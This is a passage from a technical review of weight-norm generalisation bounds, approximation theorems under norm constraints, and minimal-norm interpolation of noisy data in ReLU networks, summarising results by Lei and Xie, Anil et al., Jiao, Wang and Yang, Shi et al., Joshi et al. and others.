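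How the weight changes are added up matters most in wide networks. If training moves the incoming weight vectors of 10,000 units by 0.01 each, the Frobenius distance is 1, but the sum of the individual distances is 100. The 2017 bound of Bartlett and colleagues uses this sum when distances are measured from initialisation. With outgoing weights of 1/√k = 0.01, κ is 1 in this case, but only 0.01 if a single unit moves by 1 and the others don't move. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, κ never exceeds the product of the Frobenius distance and the length of the outgoing weight vector.

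Lei and Xie also prove a lower bound for ReLU networks that matches their upper bound up to a logarithmic factor. The lower bound applies to the class of all networks within a given Frobenius distance of the starting point. A particular trained network can have a much smaller κ than the largest κ in that class.

Lei and Xie tested the bound by training two-layer ReLU networks to distinguish 1s from 7s in 13,007 MNIST images and aeroplanes from cars in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with every image scaled to length 1. On MNIST the widths ranged from 64 to 262,144, and the largest network had about 269 million weights, more than 20,000 per image. The path norm of the change in the weights during training was much smaller than the path norm of the weights themselves. Lei and Xie report generalisation bounds below 1 even for networks with far more weights than examples. Earlier bounds often exceed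 1 for such networks and so guarantee nothing.

A bound below 1 is still a weak guarantee for a task with two classes, since random guessing has an error rate of one half. The constants are also larger than in the Frobenius bound of Golowich and colleagues. At a width of 262,144, the factor in front of κB/√n can reach about 16, compared with 2.7 in their bound for two layers. Measuring from initialisation therefore gives a better bound only if κ is at most about a sixth of the product of the full Frobenius norms.

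The networks in these experiments also learned correct labels on easy tasks, which may require only small changes to the weights. Fitting coin-toss labels on the same MNIST images would require a complexity of at least 1. If the term from the initial weights is small, Lei and Xie's bound implies that κ must be able to reach at least about 7 at the largest width.

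## Approximation theorems: what a network with bounded weights can still represent

Step 3 of the argument is that a network within the norm budget can still represent the target function. Whether it can depends on which norm the budget limits, how deep the network is and how smooth the target is.

### The absolute value with every layer capped

A two-layer ReLU network needs a norm product of at least 2 to compute the absolute value. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) proved in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* that adding layers does not lower this minimum if the norm of a matrix is its largest row sum (the sum of the absolute weights entering one unit).

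The proof bounds a total computed along a straight line of inputs, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes in the network's slope, plus the size of the slope at each far end. For the function x this total is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. A ReLU never increases the total, and a layer with row sums of at most c multiplies it by at most c, so a network with norm product K has a total of at most 2K. The slope of |x| changes by 2 at the corner, so its total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and K must be at least 2. A zigzag with 1,000 corners and slopes alternating between 1 and −1 has a total of 2,002, so it needs a K of at least 1,001 at any depth.

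Huster and colleagues extend the limit to spectral norms in an aside, arguing that the spectral norm never exceeds the largest row sum. This is false for the column (1, 1), which has row sums of 1 and a spectral norm of √2. Only a weaker statement holds for spectral norms. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) prove that a ReLU network must be linear if every spectral norm is at most 1 and the gradient has length 1 at almost every input.

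The argument starts at the output, where the last matrix is a row of weights with length at most 1. If an inactive unit removes a nonzero weight from this row, the remainder is shorter than 1, and the earlier layers cannot bring the slope back up to 1. Every unit with a nonzero outgoing weight must therefore be active at almost every input. The last ReLU then does nothing, and the last two matrices merge into one. Repeating the argument removes every ReLU and leaves a linear function. |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero but is not linear, so no such network computes it exactly.

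A deep network can still approximate |x| by gradually folding the number line in a plane. Each of m hidden layers rotates the plane and uses one ReLU to bend the negative half of the line by 180°/m towards the positive half. A bias keeps the layer's other unit active. Each bend shortens the negative half by a factor of cos(180°/m), so when the halves coincide, the output is x for positive inputs and cos(180°/m)^m · |x| for negative ones. The slope on the negative side is −0.61 with 10 hidden layers and −0.95 with 100. All the spectral norms are 1, but with 100 layers the product of the largest row sums is about 20.

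### Sorting activations

Anil and colleagues replaced the ReLU with GroupSort, an activation function that divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values in each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it does not shrink the slope. To compute |x|, the first layer multiplies x by 1/√2 and −1/√2, and sorting turns the results into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. The last layer subtracts the smaller from the larger and divides by √2. Both weight matrices have spectral norm 1, and the output is exactly |x|.

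Networks that sort in pairs can approximate every function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 on a closed and bounded set, even if each row of the first matrix has length 1 and the later matrices have largest row sums of 1. The proof starts from linear functions, which can match any two values the target takes at two points. Sorting then gives the larger or smaller of two networks' outputs, and enough of these combinations approximate the target everywhere on the set. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) gives 21 as a sufficient depth for an accuracy of 0.001 when the target is defined on the interval from 0 to 1.

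Combining two networks in this way stacks their first matrices on top of each other. This leaves the largest row sum unchanged but can raise the spectral norm from 1 to √2, so Anil and colleagues left the case of spectral norms open. The 2026 universality theorem for ReLU networks with spectral norms of at most 1 settles that case, because a sorting network can also compute ReLU. Sorting the pair (t, 0) gives ReLU(t) and a second number that the next layer can ignore.

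The difference between the activations is large in practice. Anil and colleagues trained networks with capped spectral norms to reproduce a cone of slope 1 in many dimensions, with a score of 1.00 for a perfect cone:

| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Sorting in pairs | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Sorting whole layers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

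They also trained ReLU networks on MNIST with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. The steepest slope at the training images was closer to 8, and in the worst case about 10% of the units were active for every image and so behaved linearly.

Huster and colleagues saw the same loss of expressive power on MNIST. They calculated that 95% of the images lie at least 4.06 from the nearest image of a different digit, so a function with a slope of about 0.5 could separate those images with outputs of 1 and −1. They then trained two-layer networks with 500 hidden units and a penalty on the norm product. Raising the penalty at first increased the size of the changes that provably could not alter an image's classification. Raising it further only reduced accuracy, and the guarantees were still much weaker than the distances between images allow. They were about as weak on the training images as on new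 ones, which suggests underfitting.

### Why efficient constructions have large norms

Approximation theorems usually bound the number of units or weights a network needs, but not the size of the weights. The constructions that use the fewest divide the input cube into small cells, find the cell that contains the input, look up the coefficients of a polynomial for that cell and evaluate it. These steps all tend to produce large weight norms.

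Evaluating a polynomial requires multiplication, which reduces to squaring because xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. The usual way to square a number between 0 and 1 is Yarotsky's method of 2017. It uses a tent $T_1$ that rises from 0 to 1 with slope 2 and falls back with slope −2. Applying the tent i times gives a sawtooth $T_i$ with $2^{i-1}$ teeth, and

$$x^2 \approx x - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{T_i(x)}{4^i}$$

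with an error of at most $4^{-(m+1)}$. With m = 10 the error is below 0.0000003. But the standard ReLU version of the tent has a product of spectral norms of about 8.5, so ten copies in a chain have a product of about 1.9 billion, although x² is never steeper than 2 on this interval.

Large norms are not necessary for squaring. In *Approximation bounds for norm constrained neural networks*, Jiao, Wang and Yang use a single hidden layer instead:

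$$x^2 \approx \frac{2}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{ReLU}\left(x - \frac{2i-1}{2k}\right)$$

The error is at most 1/(2k²). The norm product is 3 at any width, even if the hidden biases count as weights. Matching the accuracy of ten sawtooth steps takes 1,448 units.

Finding the right cell requires steep slopes because a ReLU network is continuous. A unit that indicates the cell must rise from 0 to 1 within a thin strip along the boundary, and a strip of width 0.001 requires a slope of 1,000.

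Looking up coefficients can require even steeper slopes. Bit extraction reduces the number of weights a network needs by packing the digits of many coefficients into one number. Two numbers that differ only in their tenth binary digit are about 0.001 apart, so a network that outputs this digit needs a slope of about 1,000. For the twentieth digit, it needs a slope of about a million.

In *On the growth of the parameters*, Holler and Morina (2026) worked out how large the individual weights become in a construction of this type. After a small modification to the construction, the weights grow no faster than a power of the network's size. For a target with four inputs and two continuous derivatives, a network with fixed depth and a width of about N has an error of order 1/N and weights of at most order $N^{2.25}$. For an error of 0.01, the bound on the weights is about 32,000, ignoring constants.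 Holler and Morina do not claim that this growth is the slowest possible.

### Approximation error as a function of the norm budget

Jiao, Wang and Yang quantified how much a norm budget reduces accuracy. Their budget K limits the product of the largest row sums, with hidden biases included. For a whole number s, a function is s-smooth if its derivatives up to order s − 1 are at most 1 in size and those of order s − 1 also have Lipschitz constants of at most 1. A 1-smooth function is therefore one with values between −1 and 1 and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The definition also extends to fractional s.

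For all s-smooth functions on the unit cube, a sufficiently wide network with a moderate number of layers has a worst-case error of at most order

$$K^{-s/(d+1)}$$

If d is greater than 2s, the worst-case error of a network with D weight matrices is at least of order

$$\left(K\sqrt{D}\right)^{-2s/(d-2s)}$$

whatever its width.

The upper bound comes from a grid with q cells along each side. The network adds up about $q^d$ terms, each a tent function centered at one grid point times a polynomial. The tents have slope q, so the sum needs a budget K of order $q^{d+1}$. The polynomials are accurate to about $q^{-s}$, which gives an upper bound of order $K^{-s/(d+1)}$ on the error.

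The lower bound follows from the limit on Rademacher complexity. Jiao, Wang and Yang count how many clearly different functions each class contains, but a shorter argument gives the same rate. Place $q^d$ points on a grid. An s-smooth function can have a bump of height $cq^{-s}$ at every point, pointing up or down in any pattern. If networks within the budget can approximate all these functions to within an error E, then for every set of coin-toss labels some network has an average score of at least $cq^{-s} - E$. This average cannot exceed the Rademacher complexity, which is at most of order $K\sqrt{D}/\sqrt{q^d}$. Hence

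$$E \ge c\,q^{-s} - C K \sqrt{D}\, q^{-d/2}$$

When d is greater than 2s, the last term shrinks faster than the bumps as the grid becomes finer. Once the grid is fine enough, the networks can no longer reproduce every pattern of bumps. A budget that keeps a network from fitting random labels therefore also keeps it from representing some legitimate, finely detailed targets.

The budget needed to reduce the error bounds grows quickly with the number of inputs. For 1-smooth functions of ten inputs, halving the upper bound on the error takes 2,048 times the budget, and halving the lower bound takes 16 times. But with ten inputs, ten weight matrices and a budget of 1,000, the lower bound on the error for the worst 1-smooth function is only about 0.007.

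Jiao, Wang and Yang also let the weight-norm bound grow with the number of examples and minimised the training error within it. The expected squared distance from the target is then at most of order $n^{-s/(d+2s+1)}$, up to a logarithmic factor. The best rate any method can achieve is $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$. For s = 3, d = 2 and 10,000 examples, these are 0.046 and 0.001, ignoring constants. The first guarantee is weaker, but it still holds for networks with far more weights than examples.

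Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, extend the bounds to other activation functions. The lower bound keeps its form. The new upper bound, for width k and a budget at least proportional to k, is

$$C_1 k^{-s/d} + \frac{C_2}{K}$$

It covers activation functions σ that are smooth near 0, vanish at 0 and have a nonzero t² term there. In the sum σ(wt) + σ(−wt), the odd terms cancel, leaving a multiple of w²t² and a small remainder, so two units can approximate t². A smaller w improves the accuracy but requires larger outgoing weights. Reaching an error of 0.001 this way requires a budget of order 1,000, while 23 ReLU units reach it with a budget of 3. Maiale and colleagues report that they can weaken the smoothness assumption considerably.

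One step in their proof treats a Lipschitz constant as a norm product. They show that when two networks are placed side by side, the combined Lipschitz constant is at most the larger of the two budgets, and conclude that the combined norm product is too. But if one network has its large weights in the first layer and the other has them in the second, the combined norm product is the product of the two budgets. Rescaling can avoid this in ReLU networks by moving all the large weights into the last layer, but most other activation functions do not allow it. The theorem may still hold because the networks they combine are built alike, but this step does not prove it.

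### A fixed norm product with growing depth

In Jiao, Wang and Yang's upper bound on approximation error, a better approximation always requires a looser limit on the weight norms. Shi and colleagues proved that for smooth enough targets, greater depth can improve the approximation without loosening the limit. Their limit applies to the split spectral norm product, which accounts for units that are never active together.

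Two hidden units are never active together if the weights and bias of one are exactly the negatives of the other's. For each weight matrix, Shi and colleagues consider the submatrices whose rows contain no such pair of opposites and whose columns contain no such pair from the layer before. They take the largest spectral norm among these submatrices and multiply the results over all layers. The product is still an upper bound on Lip(f), and for |x| it is 1 instead of 2. But this method only separates exact opposites. The two units in max(0, x) + max(0, −x − 0.1) are never active together either, but their biases aren't opposite, so the product is still 2.

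For squaring, Shi and colleagues divide each sawtooth $T_i$ by $2^i$. The result, $Z_i$, has the same corners but slopes of only 1 and −1, and the formula for x² becomes

$$x^2 \approx x - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{Z_i(x)}{2^i}$$

The network builds each sawtooth from the previous one by multiplying $Z_i$ by $2^i$ so that it covers the range from 0 to 1, applying the tent $Z_1$, and dividing by $2^i$ again. The two factors cancel in the norm product and the tent contributes a factor of 1, so only the first layer and the running sum increase the product. A network with three units per layer and ℓ hidden layers can therefore approximate x² to within $2^{-\ell}$, with a split product of at most √(2e) ≈ 2.33 at any depth.

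Shi and colleagues also avoid building steep tents separately. With $q$ cells along each side, a tent has slope $q$, but the degree-$r$ polynomial terms it multiplies are at most $q^{-r}$ in size near its grid point. If the network approximates each product as a whole, the budget for all the cells is of order $q^{d+1-r}$, which stays bounded when $r > d$.

The constant terms have no such small factor, so for these the network starts from a coarse grid, repeatedly halves the spacing and adds only the corrections at the new points. For x² on a grid with spacing h, the correction at each midpoint is a tent of height h²/4 and slope h/2. The slopes from all the grids add up to at most 1. Degrees from 1 to d need both methods combined.

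The resulting theorem covers s-smooth functions with

$$s > \frac{d}{2} + 1$$

A network of depth D can approximate functions of smoothness s in d variables with an error of order $D^{-s/d}$, up to logarithmic factors, while the width and the split product stay fixed. Without a norm limit, bit extraction reduces the error to order $D^{-2s/d}$. For s = 3 and d = 2, ignoring logarithmic factors, doubling the depth cuts the error by a factor of about 2.8 with the limit and 8 without it.

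The smoothness condition is severe in high dimensions. A function of ten inputs needs six continuous derivatives, and a function of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image needs 393. Even with one input, the theorem does not cover any function with a corner, such as the absolute value, which a network can compute with a split product of 1, or any ReLU network with a corner. The lower bound of Jiao, Wang and Yang uses a different norm and applies to s below d/2, so neither result covers targets with s between d/2 and d/2 + 1.

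### The penalised estimator

Shi and colleagues used the theorem to analyse training on noisy labels. Their estimator is the network that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(y_i - f(x_i)\right)^2 + \lambda \, \rho(f)$$

where ρ(f) is the split product. They fix the width, let the depth grow roughly as $n^{d/(2s+d)}$ and reduce λ roughly as $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$. The expected squared distance from the target is then at most of order

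$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)} \left(\log(en)\right)^{4s/(2s+d)}$$

which is the best possible rate apart from the logarithm. The expected Lipschitz constant of the fitted network stays below a fixed number as n grows. As a result, if someone shifts each new input by up to η, the bound on the squared error rises only by a multiple of η². With s = 3, d = 2 and 10,000 examples, the logarithmic factor raises the rate from 0.001 to 0.033 even before constants.

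The theorem supports step 3 more than step 2. Under the condition on s, the depth grows more slowly than √n, so a large dataset has far more examples than the network has weights. The part of the error bound that covers noise is proportional to the depth and depends only logarithmically on the norm. The network's small size is therefore the main safeguard against fitting noise, while the penalty limits how steep the fitted function is. The theorem also assumes that training finds the true minimum, and setting the depth and λ as it prescribes requires knowing s.

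In simulations, Shi and colleagues compared networks trained with and without the penalty. They used three target functions with one or two inputs, four noise levels and 100 repetitions of each setting. The networks had eight units per layer and two to ten hidden layers. A fifth of the examples served to choose the depth and the penalty. These are some of the averages for 500 examples:

| Target | d | Noise level | Squared error without penalty | Squared error with penalty | Steepest slope without penalty | Steepest slope with penalty | Steepest slope of target |
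|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly composed cosines | 1 | 0.4 | 0.0110 | 0.0113 | 34.3 | 15.2 | 12.6 |
| Repeatedly composed cosines | 2 | 0.4 | 0.0412 | 0.0344 | 25.0 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Product of cosines | 2 | 0.4 | 0.0540 | 0.0461 | 31.7 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Sum of sines | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0006 | 0.0008 | 9.2 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Sum of sines | 2 | 0.3 | 0.0078 | 0.0072 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 3.6 |

The penalty reduced the steepest slope in all 24 settings, by 31% to 75%. The error fell in all 12 settings with two inputs, but rose slightly in ten of the 12 with one input. For the sum of sines with two inputs, the penalised networks were flatter than the target at every noise level, so the penalty had begun to remove part of the target as well as the noise.

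### The smallest weight norm of a two-layer network

For two-layer networks of unlimited width, one can calculate the smallest weight norm that a function needs. Define the cost of a function as the smallest possible sum of |a| ‖w‖ over the hidden units, where w is a unit's incoming weight vector and a is its outgoing weight. With balanced units, this is half the squared parameter norm, leaving out biases. For functions of one input, Savarese, Evron, Soudry and Srebro proved in 2019 that the cost is

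$$\max\left( \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} |f''(x)| \, dx, \; \left| f'(-\infty) + f'(\infty) \right| \right)$$

The integral adds up every change in slope, including those at corners, and each unit contributes at most |a| |w| to it. The second term covers the slopes at the two ends, and is needed because even a straight line takes two ReLU units. The function x has no corners, but it equals max(0, x) − max(0, −x) and requires a total |a| |w| of 2.

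The minimum norm needed to represent a function depends on how much its slope changes in total. It is 2 for the absolute value, and also for the curve x²/2 between −1 and 1 continued by straight lines, because both slopes rise from −1 to 1. Fitting noise requires a far larger norm. With the 21 noisy labels of the opening example, the slope of any interpolating function has to change by about 190 in total on average. With 201 inputs on the same interval, the total is about 20,000. The slope needed to fit the noise grows in proportion to n, but the norm needed grows as n². In this case, a wide range of norm bounds allows the network to represent the target but not to interpolate the noisy labels.

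Ongie, Willett, Soudry and Srebro extended the formula to several inputs in 2020. Each ReLU unit bends the function along an entire hyperplane, so they work with Rf(w, b), the integral of f over the hyperplane w · x = b. If linear terms are free, the cost of a smooth function that falls off quickly is

$$\frac{1}{2(2\pi)^{d-1}} \int_{\|w\|=1} \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left| \left(-\partial_b^2\right)^{(d+1)/2} Rf(w,b) \right| \, db \, dw$$

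For odd d, the expression inside the bars is, up to sign, the derivative of order d + 1 with respect to b. For one input, the formula reduces to the integral of |f″|. Because the order of the derivative grows with d, functions of many inputs must be much smoother to be represented with a small weight norm. A bell-shaped bump $\exp(-\|x\|^2/2)$ needs only a small weight norm, about 2.4 with one input and about 7 with three.

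Shi and colleagues describe related results by Yang and Zhou, who showed that two-layer networks with a fixed limit on a norm of their weights can approximate s-smooth functions of d inputs as closely as desired if s is greater than (d + 3)/2. For rougher functions, their norm limit grows with the network's width. With ten inputs and s = 1, halving the error in their construction requires a norm limit about 45 times as large, compared with 2,048 times in the earlier bound, although the two results limit different norms.

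Some simple functions have no finite cost at all. One example is the pyramid

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0, \, 1 - |x_1| - |x_2|)$$

The pyramid function $\max(0, 1 - |x_1| - |x_2|)$ has a Lipschitz constant of only √2, but Ongie and colleagues proved that two-layer networks with bounded weight norms cannot approximate it arbitrarily closely. Each hidden unit bends the function along an entire line, whereas the pyramid's edges have finite length. Cancelling the bends beyond the pyramid takes more units at other angles, and their total weight norm grows without limit as the approximation improves. A network with one more layer can compute the pyramid exactly, with a product of Frobenius norms of 4. Four hidden units compute the positive and negative parts of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a single unit in the next layer subtracts their sum from 1 and applies the ReLU.

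## What the smallest-norm network does with noisy data

Very weak weight decay favours small weights without limiting their size. A wide network trained this way still fits every label, including the noise, but it tends to end up with nearly the smallest weights that can do so. The preference for small weights then affects only the function's values between the data points.

### One wrong label

Suppose neighbouring inputs are 0.01 apart and every label is 0 except for one wrong label of 1. A function that passes through all the points can stay at 0, climb to 1 over the last 0.01 before the wrong label and fall back to 0 over the next 0.01. Its slope goes from 0 to 100, then to −100 and back to 0, a total change of 100 + 200 + 100 = 400. By the function-space formula, 400 is also the smallest weight sum with which a two-layer network can compute this function, compared with only 2 for the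 absolute value function. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) prove in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* that joining neighbouring points with straight lines achieves the smallest weight sum of any interpolating function, so no such network can fit these labels with a smaller one.

If the labels instead follow |x| and one of them, away from the corner, is too high by 1, the cost of fitting every label is 402. If the units are balanced and the norm excludes biases, the parameter norm is about 28 for this fit and 2 for |x|. A limit of 10 on the cost therefore allows |x| but rules out the spike needed to fit the wrong label. The remaining 8 allows a spike of the same width but only 0.02 high. A bump that extends 0.1 to either side could be 0.2 high at the same cost, but it would also miss the correct labels around the wrong one.

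### The shape of the smallest-norm fit

More than one function can achieve the smallest norm. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on ten points, using a weight decay of 0.00001. Both networks reached the lowest possible cost of 4.35, but they computed different functions, because a slope can change by the same total amount gradually or abruptly.

Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, removed this ambiguity by including the hidden units' biases in the norm. They studied two-layer networks of unlimited width with one input and a linear term that did not count towards the norm. The inputs were random points between 0 and 1, and each label was the target's value plus independent noise.

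When the norm includes the biases, a change of slope at x adds √(1 + x²) times as much to the norm as it does when the biases are left out. This factor only varies between 1 and 1.41 on the interval, but its graph curves upwards, so one large corner adds slightly less than two smaller corners on either side of it.

For example, suppose the inputs 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have labels −1, 1, 1 and −1. Connecting the points with straight lines gives slopes of 10, 0 and −10, and the two corners add 10 × 1.077 + 10 × 1.166 ≈ 22.43 to the norm. Extending the two steep lines until they meet at 0.5 replaces both corners with one, which adds 20 × 1.118 ≈ 22.36. The smallest-norm network has a spike that reaches 2 between two points labelled 1, because this reduces the corners' contribution by 0.3%.

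Joshi and colleagues measured the test error by the average of |error|^p. For p from 1 up to but not including 2, they proved that, with probability approaching 1 as n grows, the error is at most

$$\frac{C}{2-p}$$

times the error of the target function itself, which consists only of noise. This holds for any noise distribution and any target with a finite Lipschitz constant. For a target of 0 and normally distributed noise, they also proved a lower bound of the same form. In that case, for p of 2 or more, the test error exceeds any fixed number with probability approaching 1.

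| Function that fits every label | Inputs | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines between neighbours | random | proportional to the noise | proportional to the noise |
| Smallest-norm network | evenly spaced | proportional to the noise | proportional to the noise |
| Smallest-norm network | random | proportional to the noise | grows without limit |

The straight lines add little error because each prediction is a weighted average of two neighbouring labels. If the target is 0 and the noise has variance σ², the squared distance between the lines and the target averages 2σ²/3, so the test error is about 1.67 times the noise floor of σ².

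Yet the straight lines and the spiky function have the same weight norm when biases do not count. The spiky function's maximum slope is also no greater. Joshi and colleagues use a lemma of Boursier and Flammarion, which shows that the smallest-norm network is never steeper than the steepest line between neighbouring data points. Any function that fits the labels must be at least that steep somewhere, so the network has the smallest Lipschitz constant of any such function as well as the smallest norm, but its squared error can still grow without limit.

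### Why squared error is the breaking point

The height of a spike depends on the gaps between inputs. Suppose four neighbouring inputs again have labels −1, 1, 1 and −1, but the gaps between them are $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_3$. The outer lines have slopes of size $2/\ell_1$ and $2/\ell_3$, so they meet at a height of

$$1 + \frac{2\ell_2}{\ell_1 + \ell_3}$$

With equal gaps the height is 2. If both outer gaps are a hundredth of the middle one, it is 101.

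Random inputs sometimes fall very close together. For large h, a gap between neighboring inputs has about a 1/h chance of being shorter than 1/h of the average gap. A spike of height h needs a short gap on both sides, so the share of spikes higher than h falls roughly as 1/h². Spikes between 10 and 100 high are about a hundred times rarer than spikes between 1 and 10 high, but their squared errors are about a hundred times larger. Each tenfold range of heights therefore contributes about equally to the mean squared error, and larger datasets add higher ranges.

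For the mean absolute error, each tenfold range contributes about a tenth as much as the one below it, so the total stays bounded. As p approaches 2, the contributions shrink more slowly from one range to the next, which produces the factor 1/(2 − p).

The mean squared error grows slowly. The highest spike among n gaps is typically of order √n, so by the same estimate the error grows in proportion to log n. Going from 10,000 to 100 million examples would only about double the error.

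With evenly spaced inputs, a spike can be at most about twice as high as the function would be without it, and Joshi and colleagues prove that the error stays within a constant factor of the noise for every p. Noise alone therefore doesn't make the squared error grow without limit; the random gaps between inputs also contribute. These gaps also affect the ends of the interval, where the network extends the line through the last two points. If the inputs of those points nearly coincide, the line is almost vertical. This is rare, but it makes the average error over all possible training sets infinite even for p = 1.

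### How dimension changes the outcome

A classifier is less sensitive to spikes because only the sign of its output matters. In *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023) studied a task where the correct label is always +1 but a random share r of the training labels is −1. They trained two-layer networks with a loss that keeps falling as outputs with the same sign as their training labels grow larger, so the weights grow forever but their direction settles. That direction satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest parameter norm at which every training output has the same sign as its label and a size of at least 1.

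With one input variable and a large training set, the network misclassifies a share of new inputs proportional to r, provided training converges to a local minimum of the norm. When a wrongly labelled point lies between two correctly labelled ones, the network's output runs in a straight line between −1 and +1 across the gap on each side, so it has the wrong sign for half of each gap. Without assuming a local minimum, Kornowski and colleagues proved only that the error lies between constant multiples of r⁵ and √r. For r = 0.1, r⁵ is 0.00001 and √r is about 0.32.

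In high dimensions, the error approaches zero. Kornowski and colleagues proved this for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, provided that the dimension is at least of order n², up to logarithms, r is below a fixed constant, and the norm is close enough to the smallest possible. The biases can give every input a positive output while adding little to the norm, so only the wrong labels need their own corrections. A new input is nearly perpendicular to all the training inputs, so these corrections barely affect it. The same geometry allows functions with a small Lipschitz constant to fit noise in high dimensions.

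Without biases, the result can be much worse. A network with two hidden units that fits even one wrong label misclassifies at least half of all new inputs. With perpendicular training inputs and five wrong labels, the norm problem has a point that training could converge to where the error is at least 0.47, even for wide networks.

Kornowski and colleagues also trained networks on 500 and 2,000 examples, with up to half the labels wrong. All the networks fitted every label. As the dimension rose relative to n, the error went from being roughly proportional to r gradually towards zero, and it became small in much lower dimensions than the theorem requires. When r was close to one half, the error stayed well above zero. Networks with 50 and 3,000 hidden units gave almost the same results.

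More data in a fixed dimension may not remove the error. In *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) proved that the error persists for interpolating functions with nearly the smallest Sobolev norm, which adds up the sizes of a function's derivatives up to a chosen order. Their theorem constrains the function, not the weights of a network. For functions of ten inputs and a norm based on squared derivatives, it covers orders 6 and 7. A function with such a small norm cannot return quickly from a wrong label to the target, so it is also wrong in a neighbourhood of the mislabelled point. With more data, these neighbourhoods shrink but become more numerous, and their total volume does not vanish.

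A larger norm would allow narrower spikes. At order 6, doubling the norm allowed for the interpolating function reduces the guaranteed error by a factor of 1,024. Similarly, making the spike in this section's opening example ten times narrower raises the norm it requires from 400 to 4,000 but cuts its squared error on new inputs to a tenth. The smallest norm can therefore be a bad choice once a network has to fit every label.

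Networks can learn such narrow spikes. In *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025) initialise most hidden units so that each is active only on a tiny cap of a sphere, and these caps shrink as n grows. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, then fits the noise with narrow spikes while the other units learn the target. Park et al. prove that the excess error approaches zero as n grows, even in a fixed dimension. The training time in their theorem grows roughly as n³.

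### Choosing an interpolant or preventing interpolation

Depending on its strength λ, weight decay either selects one of the functions that fit every label or prevents the network from fitting every label. Debarre, Denoyelle and colleagues (2020), in *Sparsest Piecewise-Linear Regression of One-Dimensional Data*, analysed the equivalent problem of penalising the total change in slope. As λ approaches 0, the fitted function passes through every point, typically with close to n − 2 corners. Above a certain λ, it is the straight line that linear regression gives. In between, the number of corners tends to fall as λ rises.

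A penalty on the weight norm guards against noise only if it is strong enough to keep the network from fitting the training data exactly. Joshi and colleagues note that, under mild assumptions, balancing the training error against the norm brings the test error down to the noise floor as the sample size n grows, even though the smallest-norm interpolant fails on the same data.

Large steps in gradient descent can have a similar effect without any penalty. According to *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024), gradient descent with step size η can settle on an interpolating function only if a weighted total of the function's changes in slope is at most 1/η − 1/2. Fitting noise at n evenly spaced inputs requires a total change of order n², so training can settle on such a function only if the step size is of order 1/n² or smaller.

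Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, calculated how the error depends on the budget. Suppose a two-layer network with a free linear term minimises the squared training error with a cost of at most M, and the target's cost is also at most M. For normally distributed noise of variance σ², the expected squared distance from the target is then at most of order

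$$M^{\frac{2d}{2d+3}} \left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)^{\frac{d+3}{2d+3}}$$

apart from logarithms. No method can improve on the dependence on n and σ² by more than logarithmic factors.

In the report's first example, with 201 inputs and a noise floor of 0.25, the target costs 2 and fitting every label costs about 20,000. Ignoring constants, the formula gives:

| Budget M | Error according to the formula |
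|---|---|
| 2 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 0.016 |
| 20,000 | 0.25 |

With one input variable, a budget ten times too large therefore does only moderate harm. When the budget is large enough for the network to interpolate the data, the error is as large as the noise floor. In high dimensions, the formula is almost proportional to the budget M, so a loose budget does more harm.

A budget that is too tight causes an error that more data cannot remove. If the target is |x| and the budget is 1, the closest function the network can compute between −1 and 1 is |x|/2 + 1/4. Its mean squared distance from the target is about 0.021 for any n.

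The right λ depends on the target and the noise. In Krogh and Hertz's formula for linear networks, it is proportional to the noise variance. Parhi and Nowak note that the λ matching a given budget also depends on the training data, and they set it by hand in their illustration.

If the noise variance is known, comparing the training error with it gives a rough check. A training error far below the noise variance means that the network has fitted the noise, and one well above it means that the penalty has removed part of the target.

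Early stopping can use the noise level in the same way. *Learning Lipschitz Functions by GD-trained Shallow Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks* (Kuzborskij and Szepesvári, 2022) analyses a rule that stops training earlier when labels are noisier and never stops it when there is no noise. With this rule, wide networks learn Lipschitz targets at the best possible rate in n, up to logarithmic factors. The rule requires the noise variance, which one can estimate on held-out data.

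One can also choose λ without a noise estimate by training the network with several values and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out data. Copying a value from another task is risky. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) uses 0.005 as the right weight decay for a network trained on images from a driving simulator, but on synthetic data a weight decay of only 0.001 made predictions worse.

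## Experiments that constrain weights or Lipschitz constants during training

The theorems describe which functions a network can represent under a given limit on its weight norms or Lipschitz constant. Training may not find those functions, and a limit loose enough to preserve accuracy may be far too loose to prevent the network from fitting noise. Experiments that vary the limit and measure the effect can test both points.

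### Random labels with weight decay

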